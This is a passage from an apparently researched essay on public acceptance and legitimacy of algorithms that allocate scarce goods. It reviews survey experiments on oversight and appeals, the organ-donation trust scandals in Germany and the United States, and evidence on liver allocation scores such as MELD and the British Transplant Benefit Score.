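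Averages also hide differences between groups. Johnson and Zhang found that poorer and more conservative parents were more favourable to using the personal knowledge of parents and counsellors, while better-off and more liberal parents preferred the algorithm. Research on schools had led them to expect that well-off parents might favour a system based on parents' requests, because such parents are used to getting what they ask for. The groups differed most sharply over these requests. Some parents thought impersonal data could reduce inequality between pupils, and others thought it left out what a parent knows about a child. The latter objection is a version of the argument for individual justice, and a more accurate model would not necessarily satisfy the parents who raised it.

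The word "algorithm" may mean different things to different respondents. Bigman and Gray showed people a picture of a supercomputer, and Rolison and colleagues referred to "autonomous computer programs". Johnson and Zhang described a system like those American schools already use to identify pupils at risk of failing. A patient who accepts a published formula for liver offers might reject an autonomous computer that picks the recipient, even if both would rank patients A and B in the same order. If a survey uses only the general term, an agency cannot learn from it which kind of system people object to.

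Differences between samples don't fully explain the conflicting results. Many of the experiments used paid online volunteers, but Kaiser and colleagues and Johnson and Zhang both used nationally representative samples and still reached opposite results. Researchers also can't tell from these surveys how far opinion has shifted since Bigman and Gray's work in 2018, because the later ones asked about different goods in different words. To settle the matter, they would need to vary the good being allocated, the alternative to the algorithm and the information given to respondents within one survey. For example, they could ask the same people about tutoring and donor livers, compare an algorithm with both a doctor and a lottery, and tell only some respondents how many lives each method would save.

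The evidence so far suggests that people hold all three objections, to different degrees. They object to weighing a life against money even when a human does it. They also object to maximising in moral matters, and more so when a machine does it. Information reduces some of the remaining resistance, as we would expect if it came from unfamiliarity, but a clear advantage in accuracy can also outweigh a moral objection without removing it.

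### Moral evidence or a limit on policy

Suppose most people in a country dislike a formula for allocating donor livers that doctors expect to save 50 more lives a year. Their dislike could be evidence that the formula is wrong, or it could be a practical constraint that the health service has to work around, like a shortage of surgeons.

Public objections can count as evidence partly because people can notice a wrong before they can explain it. If refusing to put a price on a child is part of valuing the child, as Tetlock and colleagues suggest, then a hospital that routinely calculates such prices may be losing something that its survival figures do not measure. In their third and fourth experiments, participants committed to racial equality were the least willing to base judgments on statistical differences between racial groups, and the angriest at people who did. Including a patient's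 race might make an allocation formula slightly better at predicting survival, but someone could accept that and still have a good moral reason to leave race out.

Many ethicists also doubt that maximising is always right. Dietvorst and Bartels cite a survey of 73 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, in which only 27% endorsed utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for welfare. Another 37% endorsed deontology, the view that some duties and rules bind people whatever the consequences. Public objections to maximising are therefore not obviously a mistake that more education in ethics would correct. People also object when a human employee maximises, so their view is not just a prejudice against computers.

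But some of these reactions depend on details that should not matter. Johnny's life was worth the same whether Robert thought for a minute or a week, and a director who is responsible for other patients ought to consider what a million dollars could do for them. Condemning a director for even considering the trade-off would penalize careful directors and reward thoughtless ones. It would not increase the budget either, so a hospital that refused to compare costs would still spend money on some patients and not others, without checking whether it could have helped more of them.

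The reactions also vary by community. Libertarian students saw little wrong with selling organs, while socialists disliked even some ordinary purchases. These reactions cannot all be reliable evidence about the same moral question. Tetlock and colleagues add that people claim to give sacred values infinite weight but may not do so in their actual choices. For example, parents who would refuse to name a price for a child's safety still decide how much to spend on a car.

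Even those who reject public outrage as evidence have a practical reason to consider it, since an allocation system depends on people's cooperation. But a health service that sees outrage only as an obstacle will be tempted to avoid it through wording, such as calling a cost limit a "clinical threshold". If the service treats outrage as possible evidence, it has to find out what people object to and either answer the objections or change the rule.

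Two checks can help determine how much weight to give an objection. The first is whether people make the same objection when a human does the same thing. Objections to pricing patients pass this check, and objections to maximising partly pass it. The second is whether people still object after comparing the options directly and seeing how much worse the outcomes would be if the objection were followed. Many objections to machines fail this check, since 72% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose the computer once they saw that it succeeded more often than the doctor. The remaining 28% may have knowingly accepted worse outcomes to defend a principle, or they may not have believed the figures, and researchers would have to ask them to find out.

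## Procedural legitimacy and what losing it costs

Someone who loses out in an allocation decision may still accept the result if the process seemed fair. This is the idea behind procedural legitimacy, which can be a moral claim that a decision deserves acceptance because of how it was made, or an empirical claim that people do accept it for that reason. Surveys can measure acceptance, but they can't show that a decision deserves it.

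An agency can gain acceptance it does not deserve by holding courteous hearings that never change a result. An agency that deserves acceptance may also fail to get it. Lünich and Kieslich (2022), in *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference*, note that prisoners were at high risk of catching COVID-19, yet the German public strongly opposed vaccinating them early. A careful and open process might have put prisoners near the front of the queue and angered the public. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, state that they measure only perceptions, and that no safeguard they test necessarily makes an algorithm's decisions legitimate in a democracy.

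### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Research on procedural justice began with legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people want a say in a procedure because it gives them some control over the outcome. In the 1980s the psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued instead that people care about procedures because they infer from how an authority treats them whether it regards them as full members of the community. On this view, a hearing can matter a good deal even if it cannot change the result, whereas Thibaut and Walker's theory implies that such a hearing is worth little.

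Some evidence favours Lind and Tyler. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 1990 experiment in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when they spoke too late to affect the decision. In 1977, Robert Folger found that being heard made people feel less unjustly treated even when their outcome did not improve.

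Researchers in this tradition usually name four things that raise acceptance. Voice is the chance to state one's case. Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone, based on facts. Respect is polite treatment that takes a person's rights seriously. Trust here means the belief that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do right by the people affected.

Procedural fairness matters most to people who lose, according to a 1996 review by Joel Brockner and Batia Wiesenfeld that Wang and colleagues cite. This is important when goods are scarce, because an allocation rule may disappoint far more people than it satisfies. In Tyler's research, people who got worse outcomes were still willing to comply with an authority whose process they considered fair. But a fair process has limits. Martin and Waldman cite several studies of American courts in which people who disagreed with a ruling also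 thought less of the court.

### What a human supplies and what an algorithm could

An algorithm can provide neutrality at least as well as a person can, and many people believe it does. In the British survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues, 82.0% thought AI would allocate livers with less bias than humans, and 89% thought it would be more consistent. But most respondents doubted that it could provide the other elements: 73.3% thought AI less likely to consider the nuances of a case, and 61.6% agreed that it would dehumanise healthcare.

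A system can be consistent without being neutral. Lünich and Kieslich describe the software that the German state of Bavaria used to assign vaccination appointments in early 2021, which favoured older people within a priority group. The group that included 80-year-olds also included younger people at high risk, such as medical staff. The software gave each of these younger people a random age between 80 and 100, so most of them ranked ahead of people who really were 80. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and staff had to contact them manually.

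Claimants have voice only if someone can act on what they say, including facts missing from the algorithm's data. When an algorithm makes the decision, they can still have voice by appealing to a person, and written reasons help them decide what to say in the appeal. However, they get it later than they would from an official who listens before deciding.

Respect and trust are harder to replace. A polite automated letter is better than a rude official, but few people would feel respected because a program was polite. Software has no motives, so claimants have to judge the motives of the agency using it. They might keep trusting a welfare office that introduces an algorithm to pay them faster, but probably not one that introduces it to find reasons to refuse them.

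### Human oversight and appeals in experiments

Martin and Waldman ran nine online surveys, each with 384 to 538 American respondents, about companies that use algorithms to choose advertisements and songs, remove videos, hire staff and settle insurance claims. Respondents read up to 30 short descriptions and used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate.

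Decisions scored much higher when they went the person's way. When the description mentioned no safeguard, favorable decisions averaged 33.23 and unfavorable ones −4.07. When the person could appeal to a review board, the averages were 35.83 and 17.89. The appeal roughly halved the gap while barely changing scores for favorable decisions, though this comparison draws on separate surveys. Within a single survey, averaged over good and bad outcomes, decisions that could be appealed scored 8.33 points higher than those where the person was only told that a computer had decided. Hiring a professional to oversee the algorithm made no detectable difference compared with the same notice (−0.44).

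An appeal did not make up for bad grounds. When the algorithm had partly relied on race, respondents rated decisions with bad outcomes −43.59 on average without an appeal and −33.17 with one. Even decisions in the person's favor averaged well below zero. This is some reassurance that respondents did not accept every decision just because the procedure was good.

Human oversight did better when the same researchers asked about government. In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022), 294 people rated decisions by algorithms and another 305 rated decisions by humans. The decisions described to them concerned potholes, school funds, police patrols, parole, and services under Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes.

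| Who decides | Average legitimacy (−100 to +100) |
|---|---|
| Algorithm with a professional overseeing it | 8.94 |
| Algorithm, with notice to citizens | −3.86 |
| Humans alone | −8.72 |
| Algorithm, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.39 |

Respondents preferred a combination of humans and an algorithm to either alone. Oversight added 12.72 points to the rating of an algorithm with notice for health services, but a negligible 2.34 for potholes. In the experiment *Fair governance with humans and machines*, participants similarly rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest of four arrangements and full automation as the least fair.

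It's unclear why an overseer helped a government algorithm but not a company's. Every description in the government survey gave an error rate, between 10% and 50%, which may have made readers want somebody checking. Each extra 10 percentage points of mistakes lowered legitimacy by 10.80 points for an algorithm and 14.84 for human decision-makers. Legitimacy was 11.08 points higher with oversight than with notice, about the same gain as cutting the algorithm's error rate by 10 percentage points. Respondents had no information on whether the overseer corrected any mistakes.

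### Teachers or prisoners first

Lünich and Kieslich surveyed 1,602 Germans about COVID-19 vaccine allocation in March and April 2021, when doses were still scarce and the general public could not yet get them. Each participant read that either a computer system or STIKO, Germany's standing commission on vaccination, had drawn up a plan to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. Participants then said how far they accepted, agreed with and were satisfied with the decision.

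Participants preferred early vaccination for teachers, which they rated 4.31 out of 5, to early vaccination for prisoners, which they rated 2.09. Putting prisoners first lowered the perceived legitimacy of the decision by 0.66 points on a five-point scale. Trust in the decision-maker, whether the commission or the computer, made no detectable difference to this effect, though the researchers had expected it to be weaker among people who trusted the decision-maker.

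The estimated baseline for legitimacy was 3.39 with the commission and 3.36 with the computer. Lünich and Kieslich did not formally test that gap, so it is only suggestive, but it is much smaller than the effect of who got the vaccine. The experiment included no appeal, and participants heard almost nothing about how the commission or the computer had reached its plan. So although the experiment shows how much legitimacy an agency can lose by choosing a disliked priority, it does not show how much a better procedure could restore.

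### Appeals in a real benefit system

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) studied Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The government had announced that it would use AI to award the benefit. Of the 1,462 participants, 739 answered for themselves and the rest tried to predict others' answers. Participants compared public servants, who would take four weeks, with an AI program that was up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20% more claims. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

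When the AI and public servants were equally fast and accurate, the average was 45.4, a slight preference for public servants. The researchers told some participants that claimants could appeal to a human if they felt the AI had wrongly rejected them. Participants believed this, but it did not significantly affect their preferences. The estimated effect was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for differences in accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) adds that the appeal slightly raised trust in the AI without changing people's basic view of its use.

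Universal Credit claimants were, on average, 5.7 points more reluctant than non-claimants to let the AI decide. Non-claimants underestimated this reluctance even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a current claimant, did not detectably improve their guesses. A government that relies on a general opinion poll could therefore overestimate how acceptable its system is to claimants.

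### Is it the human or the appeal?

Only one of these experiments varied the decider, the appeal and the error rate independently. Wang and colleagues asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. The systems differed in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal, a human assessment from the start or an independent audit for bias.

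| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can get a human review | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

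Job seekers separately valued having a human make the decision and being able to appeal it, and they gave more weight to the human. On average, human involvement mattered to them about as much as rejecting 20 fewer qualified applicants in every 100. If an employer had to choose between human involvement and fewer wrongful rejections, job seekers could prefer the option that wrongly rejects many more people.

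Wang and colleagues also tested Thibaut and Walker's explanation. If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, they should value it more when the system makes more errors. But the value respondents placed on an appeal hardly changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, and the change stayed within limits the researchers had set in advance. This fits Lind and Tyler's view that people value being heard for its own sake. But respondents may also have doubted that an appeal works in a system that makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for one.

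This experiment concerned hiring rather than a public service, and appealing took applicants no time or effort. But its design helps explain why an appeal mattered here and not in the Universal Credit study. Job seekers saw two systems side by side and could notice that only one offered an appeal. Each participant in the benefits study read about a single arrangement, with or without an appeal, and may have assumed that one existed anyway. Martin and Waldman's respondents valued appeals mainly after somebody had lost. An appeal may help refused claimants accept the result even if it does little to make a new system popular.

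The evidence therefore supports providing both human involvement and appeals in a welfare agency, but it does not show that one can replace the other. The job seekers learned only that a review was available, not how often it changed a decision. If people value an appeal without knowing whether it works, an agency can gain their approval even while neglecting its reviews.

### When trust in organ donation falls

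Doubts about a system do not always change what people do. The job seekers rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5 but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. Someone who needs a job or a benefit often has to accept a process they dislike. Organ donors, by contrast, can withdraw without losing anything themselves, and the people harmed are strangers on a waiting list. Lost legitimacy should therefore be most likely to cause deaths in organ donation.

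In 1980 the BBC programme *Panorama* questioned whether doctors' tests for brain death were valid. Referrals of potential donors took 15 months to recover, according to research cited in *Media content analysis of the introduction of a “soft opt‐out” system*. Publicity can also increase donation, as it did in Italy after the widely reported shooting of a seven-year-old boy whose parents donated his organs.

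A scandal over organ allocation broke in Germany in 2012, when doctors at several transplant centres were found to have falsified medical data to move their own patients up the liver waiting list, for instance by reporting dialysis that had not taken place. The national procurement organisation recorded 1,200 deceased donors in 2011, 1,046 in 2012 and 876 in 2013, a fall of 27% in two years. By 2017 the number was down to 797.

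The scandal cannot explain all of this, because the number of donors had already fallen by about 7% between 2010 and 2011, before the public knew of the manipulation. Kevin Schulte and colleagues analysed German hospital records in 2018 and found that the number of potential donors had grown while hospitals identified and reported fewer of them. Hospital staff may have lost faith in the system too, but they may also have lacked time, money or training. The timing makes it plausible that a loss of trust caused part of the fall, but does not show how large a part.

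### The American registry removals

In the United States, the damaging reports concerned both allocation and procurement (the recovery of organs from donors). *The New York Times* reported in February 2025 that officials often skipped patients at the top of waiting lists. The Center for Health Journalism's *Here's who suffers most when thousands opt out of organ donor lists* recounts the newspaper's July report of cases in which staff had begun preparing to recover organs from patients who still showed signs of life.

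Federal officials were already investigating the procurement organisation that served Kentucky. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees transplantation, describes a complaint that senior staff there directed an organ recovery to go ahead in 2021 even though the patient had shown clear signs of life several times. In August 2026 the federal health department, HHS, began to decertify the organisation's successor, Network for Hope, after reviews found persistent safety failures.

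Many people reacted by leaving donor registries. After the Kentucky case became public in 2024, an average of 170 people a day left the national registry over the next week, about ten times the usual rate, according to CBS News. After the July 2025 reports, the average reached 412 a day, up from 52 a day the week before. These figures appear in Awesome Capital's *Mass exodus from organ donor registries* (2025), a copy of a news story, and exclude state-run registries.

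The distrust spread to places with no reported misconduct. Removals from Michigan's donor registry rose by about 55% from the previous year, although none of the cases in the federal report happened there, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Michigan donor registry drops amid national organ donation probe* (2025). In Kentucky, new registrations fell 14%, from 87,238 in 2024 to 75,242 in 2025, according to figures Donate Life Kentucky (2026) gave state legislators.

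The supply of organs also fell, though by much less than these figures might suggest. The country had 16,988 deceased donors in 2024, according to HRSA's *Organ transplants exceeded 48,000 in 2024*. Celine Gounder's *Who decides that you are dead?* reports that 8,129 people donated after their hearts had stopped in 2025, 49% of all deceased donors, which implies a total of about 16,600. The total therefore fell by roughly 2%. AOPO (2026), the association of procurement organisations, says this was the first annual decline in 14 years. Deceased kidney donors fell by 4%, from 15,937 to 15,274, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026).

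This had little effect on patients in the first year. Living people donated more kidneys, and hospitals discarded fewer kidneys from deceased donors. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative, which campaigns for more living donation, counts 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024, a decline of 0.4%. Transplants of all organs reached a record of more than 49,000, according to UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip*.

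### What caused the fall

The registry removals themselves can account for almost none of the drop in donors. The Center for Health Journalism puts the removals at more than 5,400. If 3 in every 1,000 people die in circumstances that allow donation, a figure often quoted in the United States, those removals would mean about 16 fewer donors, spread over several decades. The country had roughly 400 fewer donors in a single year.

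Distrust could have reduced donation faster through relatives, who usually decide when a dying patient has never registered. More of them may have refused after reading the news. But procurement staff under federal investigation may also have become more cautious about which patients to pursue. That caution would lower the number of donors even if families' trust had not changed, though some of it would protect patients.

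The timing also makes the cause harder to identify, because the Kidney Transplant Collaborative dates the decline in transplants from June 2025, a month before the reports that set off the largest wave of removals. Earlier coverage might have contributed, but so might something unrelated to trust. AOPO blames the newspaper for the removals, but it represents the organisations that the newspaper criticised. UNOS, a nonprofit with a long history of running the transplant system, says only that the decrease "needs to be better understood". A convincing estimate would need monthly records from each region of how often staff approached families and how often families refused.

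The American figures are also better evidence about fear of procurement than about unfair allocation. In mid-July 2025, five months after the report on skipped waiting lists, there were only 52 removals a day. Removals may have risen and fallen again in between, but the large recorded waves followed stories that made people fear for their own lives. The German scandal is the closer parallel to a dispute over who should allocate organs, because it concerned fairness between patients.

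These cases are evidence that trust can affect the supply of organs. Because people committed the misconduct in both countries, the cases are not evidence that using AI would reduce trust. A human decision-maker does not automatically protect trust either, since the German doctors exploited a system that relied on their reports.

### Would people stop donating if AI chose the recipient?

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 British participants whether they agreed that they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used to allocate livers. Most (72.7%) disagreed, 16.8% were neutral, and 10.5% agreed.

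The majority is encouraging, but the 10.5% matters more for supply. That is only 18 people, and with a sample this small, the population share could easily be anywhere from 6% to 15%, even if these online volunteers resembled the public. Agreeing that one is "less likely" to donate is also a much smaller step than leaving a registry. Some of the 18 might never act on their doubts, and their families might consent anyway.

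The answers describe how people feel about AI when nothing has gone wrong. Donors in Germany and the United States reacted to news of specific abuses, and a survey taken in a calm year would probably not have predicted this. Researchers could study how an AI scandal might affect donation by showing people a realistic failure, such as the Bavarian age error in a liver ranking, and comparing their reactions with those to an equally serious failure by a committee.

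Even a small fall in donation could matter, because each deceased donor can supply organs to several patients. The more lives a better allocation method saves with the same organs, the larger the fall in donation would have to be to cancel its benefit.

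## How outcomes differ when people or algorithms allocate

A health service needs to know how many lives an allocation method saves before it can decide whether the method is worth some public distrust. Researchers can estimate this in three main ways. In a trial, they assign patients or hospitals to different methods, preferably at random. In a before-and-after comparison, they compare results before and after a change, but anything else that changed at the same time can mislead them. In a simulation, they apply a new method to old records and predict what would have happened. Organ schemes are hard to test in trials because everyone on a national list competes for the same organs, so the main evidence on liver allocation comes from before-and-after comparisons and simulations.

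### Outcomes missing from the records

A hospital learns how long a patient lives after a transplant only if the patient receives one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. An algorithm learns from recorded outcomes, or labels, which exist only for the people earlier decision-makers selected.

In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have identical blood tests. A surgeon transplants the 60 who look strong, and 54 of them (90%) are alive a year later. The surgeon turns down the other 40 as too frail. An algorithm that has only the blood tests and the outcomes will predict 90% survival for all 100. The records can't show whether that prediction is right, because they don't include how the 40 would have done with a transplant. If only 20 of them would have survived, the true figure is 74%, and a hospital that relied on the algorithm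 and transplanted all 100 would lose 16 more patients than it expected. If 36 would have survived, the prediction is right and the surgeon's impression of frailty didn't help predict survival.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers who see similar cases. Suppose two surgeons take patients by rota, and one accepts 80 in every 100 while the other accepts 60. Researchers can let an algorithm pick 20 of the first surgeon's 80 to refuse, because they know what happened to the remaining 60. If fewer of those 60 died than of the second surgeon's 60, the algorithm chose better.

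Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to New York bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Their simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime among defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. However, bail is not a scarce good, and the method cannot test an algorithm that would accept people whom every human refused.

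The benefit of a liver transplant is even harder to measure, because it is the difference between how long a patient would survive with the transplant and without it, and we can observe only one of these for each patient.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also predict accurately and still allocate badly if it predicts the wrong thing. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). American health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software estimated how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

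The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the cutoff score for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

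Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection in which Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is based on the assumption that the programme should help the people with the most chronic illness. A hospital that wanted to help those who would improve most might need a different list, since some very ill patients gain little from extra appointments.

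A hospital that checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have judged it a success. Death is a better prediction target than cost because it is clear whether someone has died, but an allocation rule can still count deaths over the wrong period or among the wrong people.

### From doctors' categories to a blood-test score

Until 2002, American transplant programmes put liver patients into broad categories of urgency. The category depended partly on a doctor's grading of fluid in the abdomen and of confusion caused by liver disease, and for the most urgent patients on whether they were in intensive care. Within a category, waiting time counted heavily. In February 2002 the national organ network replaced these categories for most adults with MELD, which estimates the risk of dying within three months without a transplant. The original formula was:

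MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Blood levels of bilirubin and creatinine, in milligrams per decilitre, reflect how well the liver and kidneys work, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, a creatinine of 1.5 and an INR of 1.2 scores about 18 on a scale from 6 to 40.

The MELD score is based on the principle that the sickest patient should come first, in line with the federal rules on organs. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that MELD does not account for deaths after the transplant.

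*Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan* (Freeman, Wiesner and colleagues, 2004) compared the years before and after the switch to MELD. Fewer patients died on the waiting list or became too ill for surgery, and early survival after a transplant did not get worse. But surgeons also performed more transplants that year, which would have prevented some deaths under any ranking. New registrations also fell, probably because doctors no longer had a reason to list patients early to build up waiting time. The comparison supports a modest benefit from MELD but doesn't show its exact size.

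Clearer evidence suggests that the old categories encouraged manipulation. In *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, Snyder (2010) found that intensive-care use among transplant candidates fell once it stopped affecting priority, especially where several transplant centres competed. Some doctors had apparently been admitting patients to intensive care to move them up the list.

MELD was itself biased against women. Women tend to have less muscle than men and therefore less creatinine in the blood, so a woman could score lower than a man whose kidneys worked equally well. The version that the American network adopted in 2023 adds points for women. Researchers could measure and correct this bias because the formula was public and identical for everyone. A similar bias would have been much harder to detect in the judgments of hundreds of doctors.

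### Exceptions for liver cancer

Some patients are in more danger than their blood tests suggest. A person with a small liver tumour may have a liver that works well and a low MELD score, but the tumour can grow until a transplant would no longer help. American policy gave many of these patients extra points from the start. In 2002, a patient with a single tumour of two to five centimetres got 29 points. Officials cut this to 24 in 2003 and to 22 in 2005, as it became clear that cancer patients were getting livers too easily.

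According to *Shrinking Giants*, since May 2019 eligible cancer patients have received an exception score three points below the median MELD score at transplant in their area, after a mandatory six-month wait.

A fixed number of points for a diagnosis is still a rule, but people use discretion when a hospital requests a higher score for a particular patient. In the United States, transplant professionals on the National Liver Review Board judge these requests. *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*, from the American organ network OPTN, sets out revised guidance for the hospitals and the reviewers. Written guidance makes the board's decisions more consistent, but reviewers still have to decide whether an unusual patient should move ahead of others whose cases they have not read.

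Some patients appear to have died because others received exceptions. *Shrinking Giants* reports a 2017 analysis of Eurotransplant, an organ-sharing network of several European countries. Among cancer patients with standard exceptions, 22.6% died or became too sick for a transplant, compared with 34.3% of patients without exceptions. A gap this large suggests that the exceptions were too generous, although the two groups have different diseases, so equal rates would not necessarily be fair.

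*Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that American cancer patients also remained better off in waiting time, transplant rates and death rates despite the reforms. Its simulations suggest that ranking everyone by expected benefit could prevent a loss of life-years.

In a smaller Canadian before-and-after study, *Median Meld at Transplant Minus 3 Reduces the Mortality of Non-Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Pouramin, Allen and colleagues (2024) reviewed the charts of 266 patients listed between 2015 and 2023. They found fewer deaths among patients without cancer under the median-minus-three method, which suggests that lowering the exception helps. The study covered few patients at a single hospital programme, so changes in staff or in the supply of livers could account for some of the difference.

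MELD alone would have left many cancer patients waiting for a liver transplant until their tumours had spread. Exceptions gave these patients extra points, but for years people set the number too high, which harmed patients without cancer. Most of that harm came from the number of points set in the rule, not from doctors' individual requests.

### What the British simulation compared

The British liver score was meant to avoid special points by putting urgency and survival after the transplant into one calculation. Before it was adopted, Allen and colleagues ran a simulation on patient registrations they had not used to build their models. They allocated the same livers in three ways: by the risk of dying on the list, by expected survival after a transplant, and by the difference between the two, the Transplant Benefit Score. They then compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life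 under each method with those under the centres' actual allocations.

The benefit score performed best. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* likewise reports that it reduced deaths and produced the most years of life across the whole list. The comparison with real allocations is valuable because doctors made those choices with the patients in front of them. But a simulation has to estimate outcomes for every patient whose allocation it changes, such as how long someone would have lived with a liver that in reality went to another patient. Those estimates don't account for important facts missing from the records.

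### Deaths on the British waiting list

The results since 2018 broadly match the simulation, though they are weaker after the first two years. Allen and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in waiting-list deaths in those two years and better survival from registration. NHS Blood and Transplant has since followed thousands more adults. Its yearly counts, added together, give the following shares of patients who died on the list or came off it because their condition had worsened.

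| Time since joining the list | Registered before the scheme | Registered since March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 5.6% (155 of 2,779) | 3.6% (247 of 6,938) |
| One year | 10.9% (307 of 2,808) | 8.6% (534 of 6,238) |
| Two years | 12.9% (243 of 1,884) | 11.1% (589 of 5,330) |

If the earlier one-year rate had continued, about 682 of the 6,238 patients would have died or deteriorated within a year, instead of 534. If the scheme caused all of the improvement, it prevented roughly 148 of these outcomes over six and a half years.

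The 2018 reform replaced the geographic zones with a national list, and also replaced the choice made within each centre with a score. A very sick patient in Newcastle could now receive a liver from Cornwall, which might have saved lives even if a committee of doctors had ranked the national list. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how much better the software was than the doctors. The patients joining the list may also have changed, and Kourounis and colleagues warn that studies using transplant registries often have missing data and unmeasured differences.

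The improvement has also shrunk. The one-year figure rose from 7.1% for patients registered in the first two years of the scheme to 9.2% for those registered afterwards. This was partly due to the pandemic, as the figure peaked at 12% for patients who joined in 2020/21. The share of patients who had a transplant within twelve months also fell, from 74% of those registered in the scheme's first year to about 60% of those registered since 2020. Deaths nevertheless stayed mostly below their earlier level. That would be expected if the score was sending livers to patients close to death, but healthier patients joining the list could have had the same effect.

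NHS Blood and Transplant found no significant difference in survival at ninety days or one year after the transplant. A year is too short to show whether the scheme achieves its larger aim of adding years of life.

### Why younger patients scored lower

After the scheme began, livers went more often to older patients and less often to younger ones. To see why, researchers applied the score to data from patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023, combined with synthetic data designed to resemble it. The two age groups had equally severe liver disease by the British, European and American measures.

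| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older patients are frailer, so they could plausibly survive for less time without a transplant. But the score also predicts that patients over 60 would live as long after a transplant as people decades younger, which is odd. It does so because it counts only the first five years. Suppose a woman of 30 would live two years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a man of 65 would live one year without a transplant and 12 with one. She would gain 33 years over her lifetime and he would gain 11, but he ranks first because he gains four years within the five-year limit and she gains three.

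The designers had a statistical reason to limit how many years of survival the scheme counts, since nobody can observe thirty-year survival under current treatment. But as in the cost example, the software predicts a quantity that people could measure rather than the one they care about. The scheme gives no weight to a 30-year-old's life after 35, which someone who hears that it "maximises life-years" would probably not guess.

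The waiting-list predictions may be distorted too. Doctors tend to transplant the patients who are deteriorating fastest, so the records seldom show how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. This is selective labels in reverse, because the transplant hides the outcome of waiting. The error could differ between younger and older patients.

In the Edinburgh data, some older patients scored high enough to expect an offer even though their disease was too mild to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients did not score that high until they were severely ill. The American and Eurotransplant systems showed no such age preference.

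Still, there was a case for the shift towards older patients. Death rates on the list evened out across the age range after 2018, which means that older patients had previously been more likely to die waiting. The scheme did well if the goal is to prevent deaths on the list, but it may have sent many livers to the wrong patients if the goal is to gain the most years of life over patients' lifetimes. A doctor who preferred the 30-year-old would have made outcomes worse under the first goal and better under the second.

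The scheme's treatment of liver cancer patients raised a similar concern. In NHS Blood and Transplant's simulation, they made up 21% of the list but came top for fewer than 10% of donors. They may gain less from a transplant than other patients, but Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite independent simulations which suggest that the score is too simple to predict their benefit accurately. The American system gave liver cancer patients too much priority, so neither country's first attempt at weighing cancer against liver failure worked well.

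### The 2025 review of the British scheme

In April 2025 several patient charities called for changes to the National Liver Offering Scheme in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for independent experts to check the calculation, for NHS Blood and Transplant to share it openly, and for a review of the weight given to age. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease, is often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties, so its patients had particular reason to object to how the scheme treated age.

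An official committee was already reviewing the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the committee's draft report, describes the committee's main recommendations. The committee wanted to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, give standard exception points for certain diagnoses, and introduce an appeals process immediately. It also proposed a tool for calculating a patient's score and a single system to replace the separate lists for cancer and rarer conditions.

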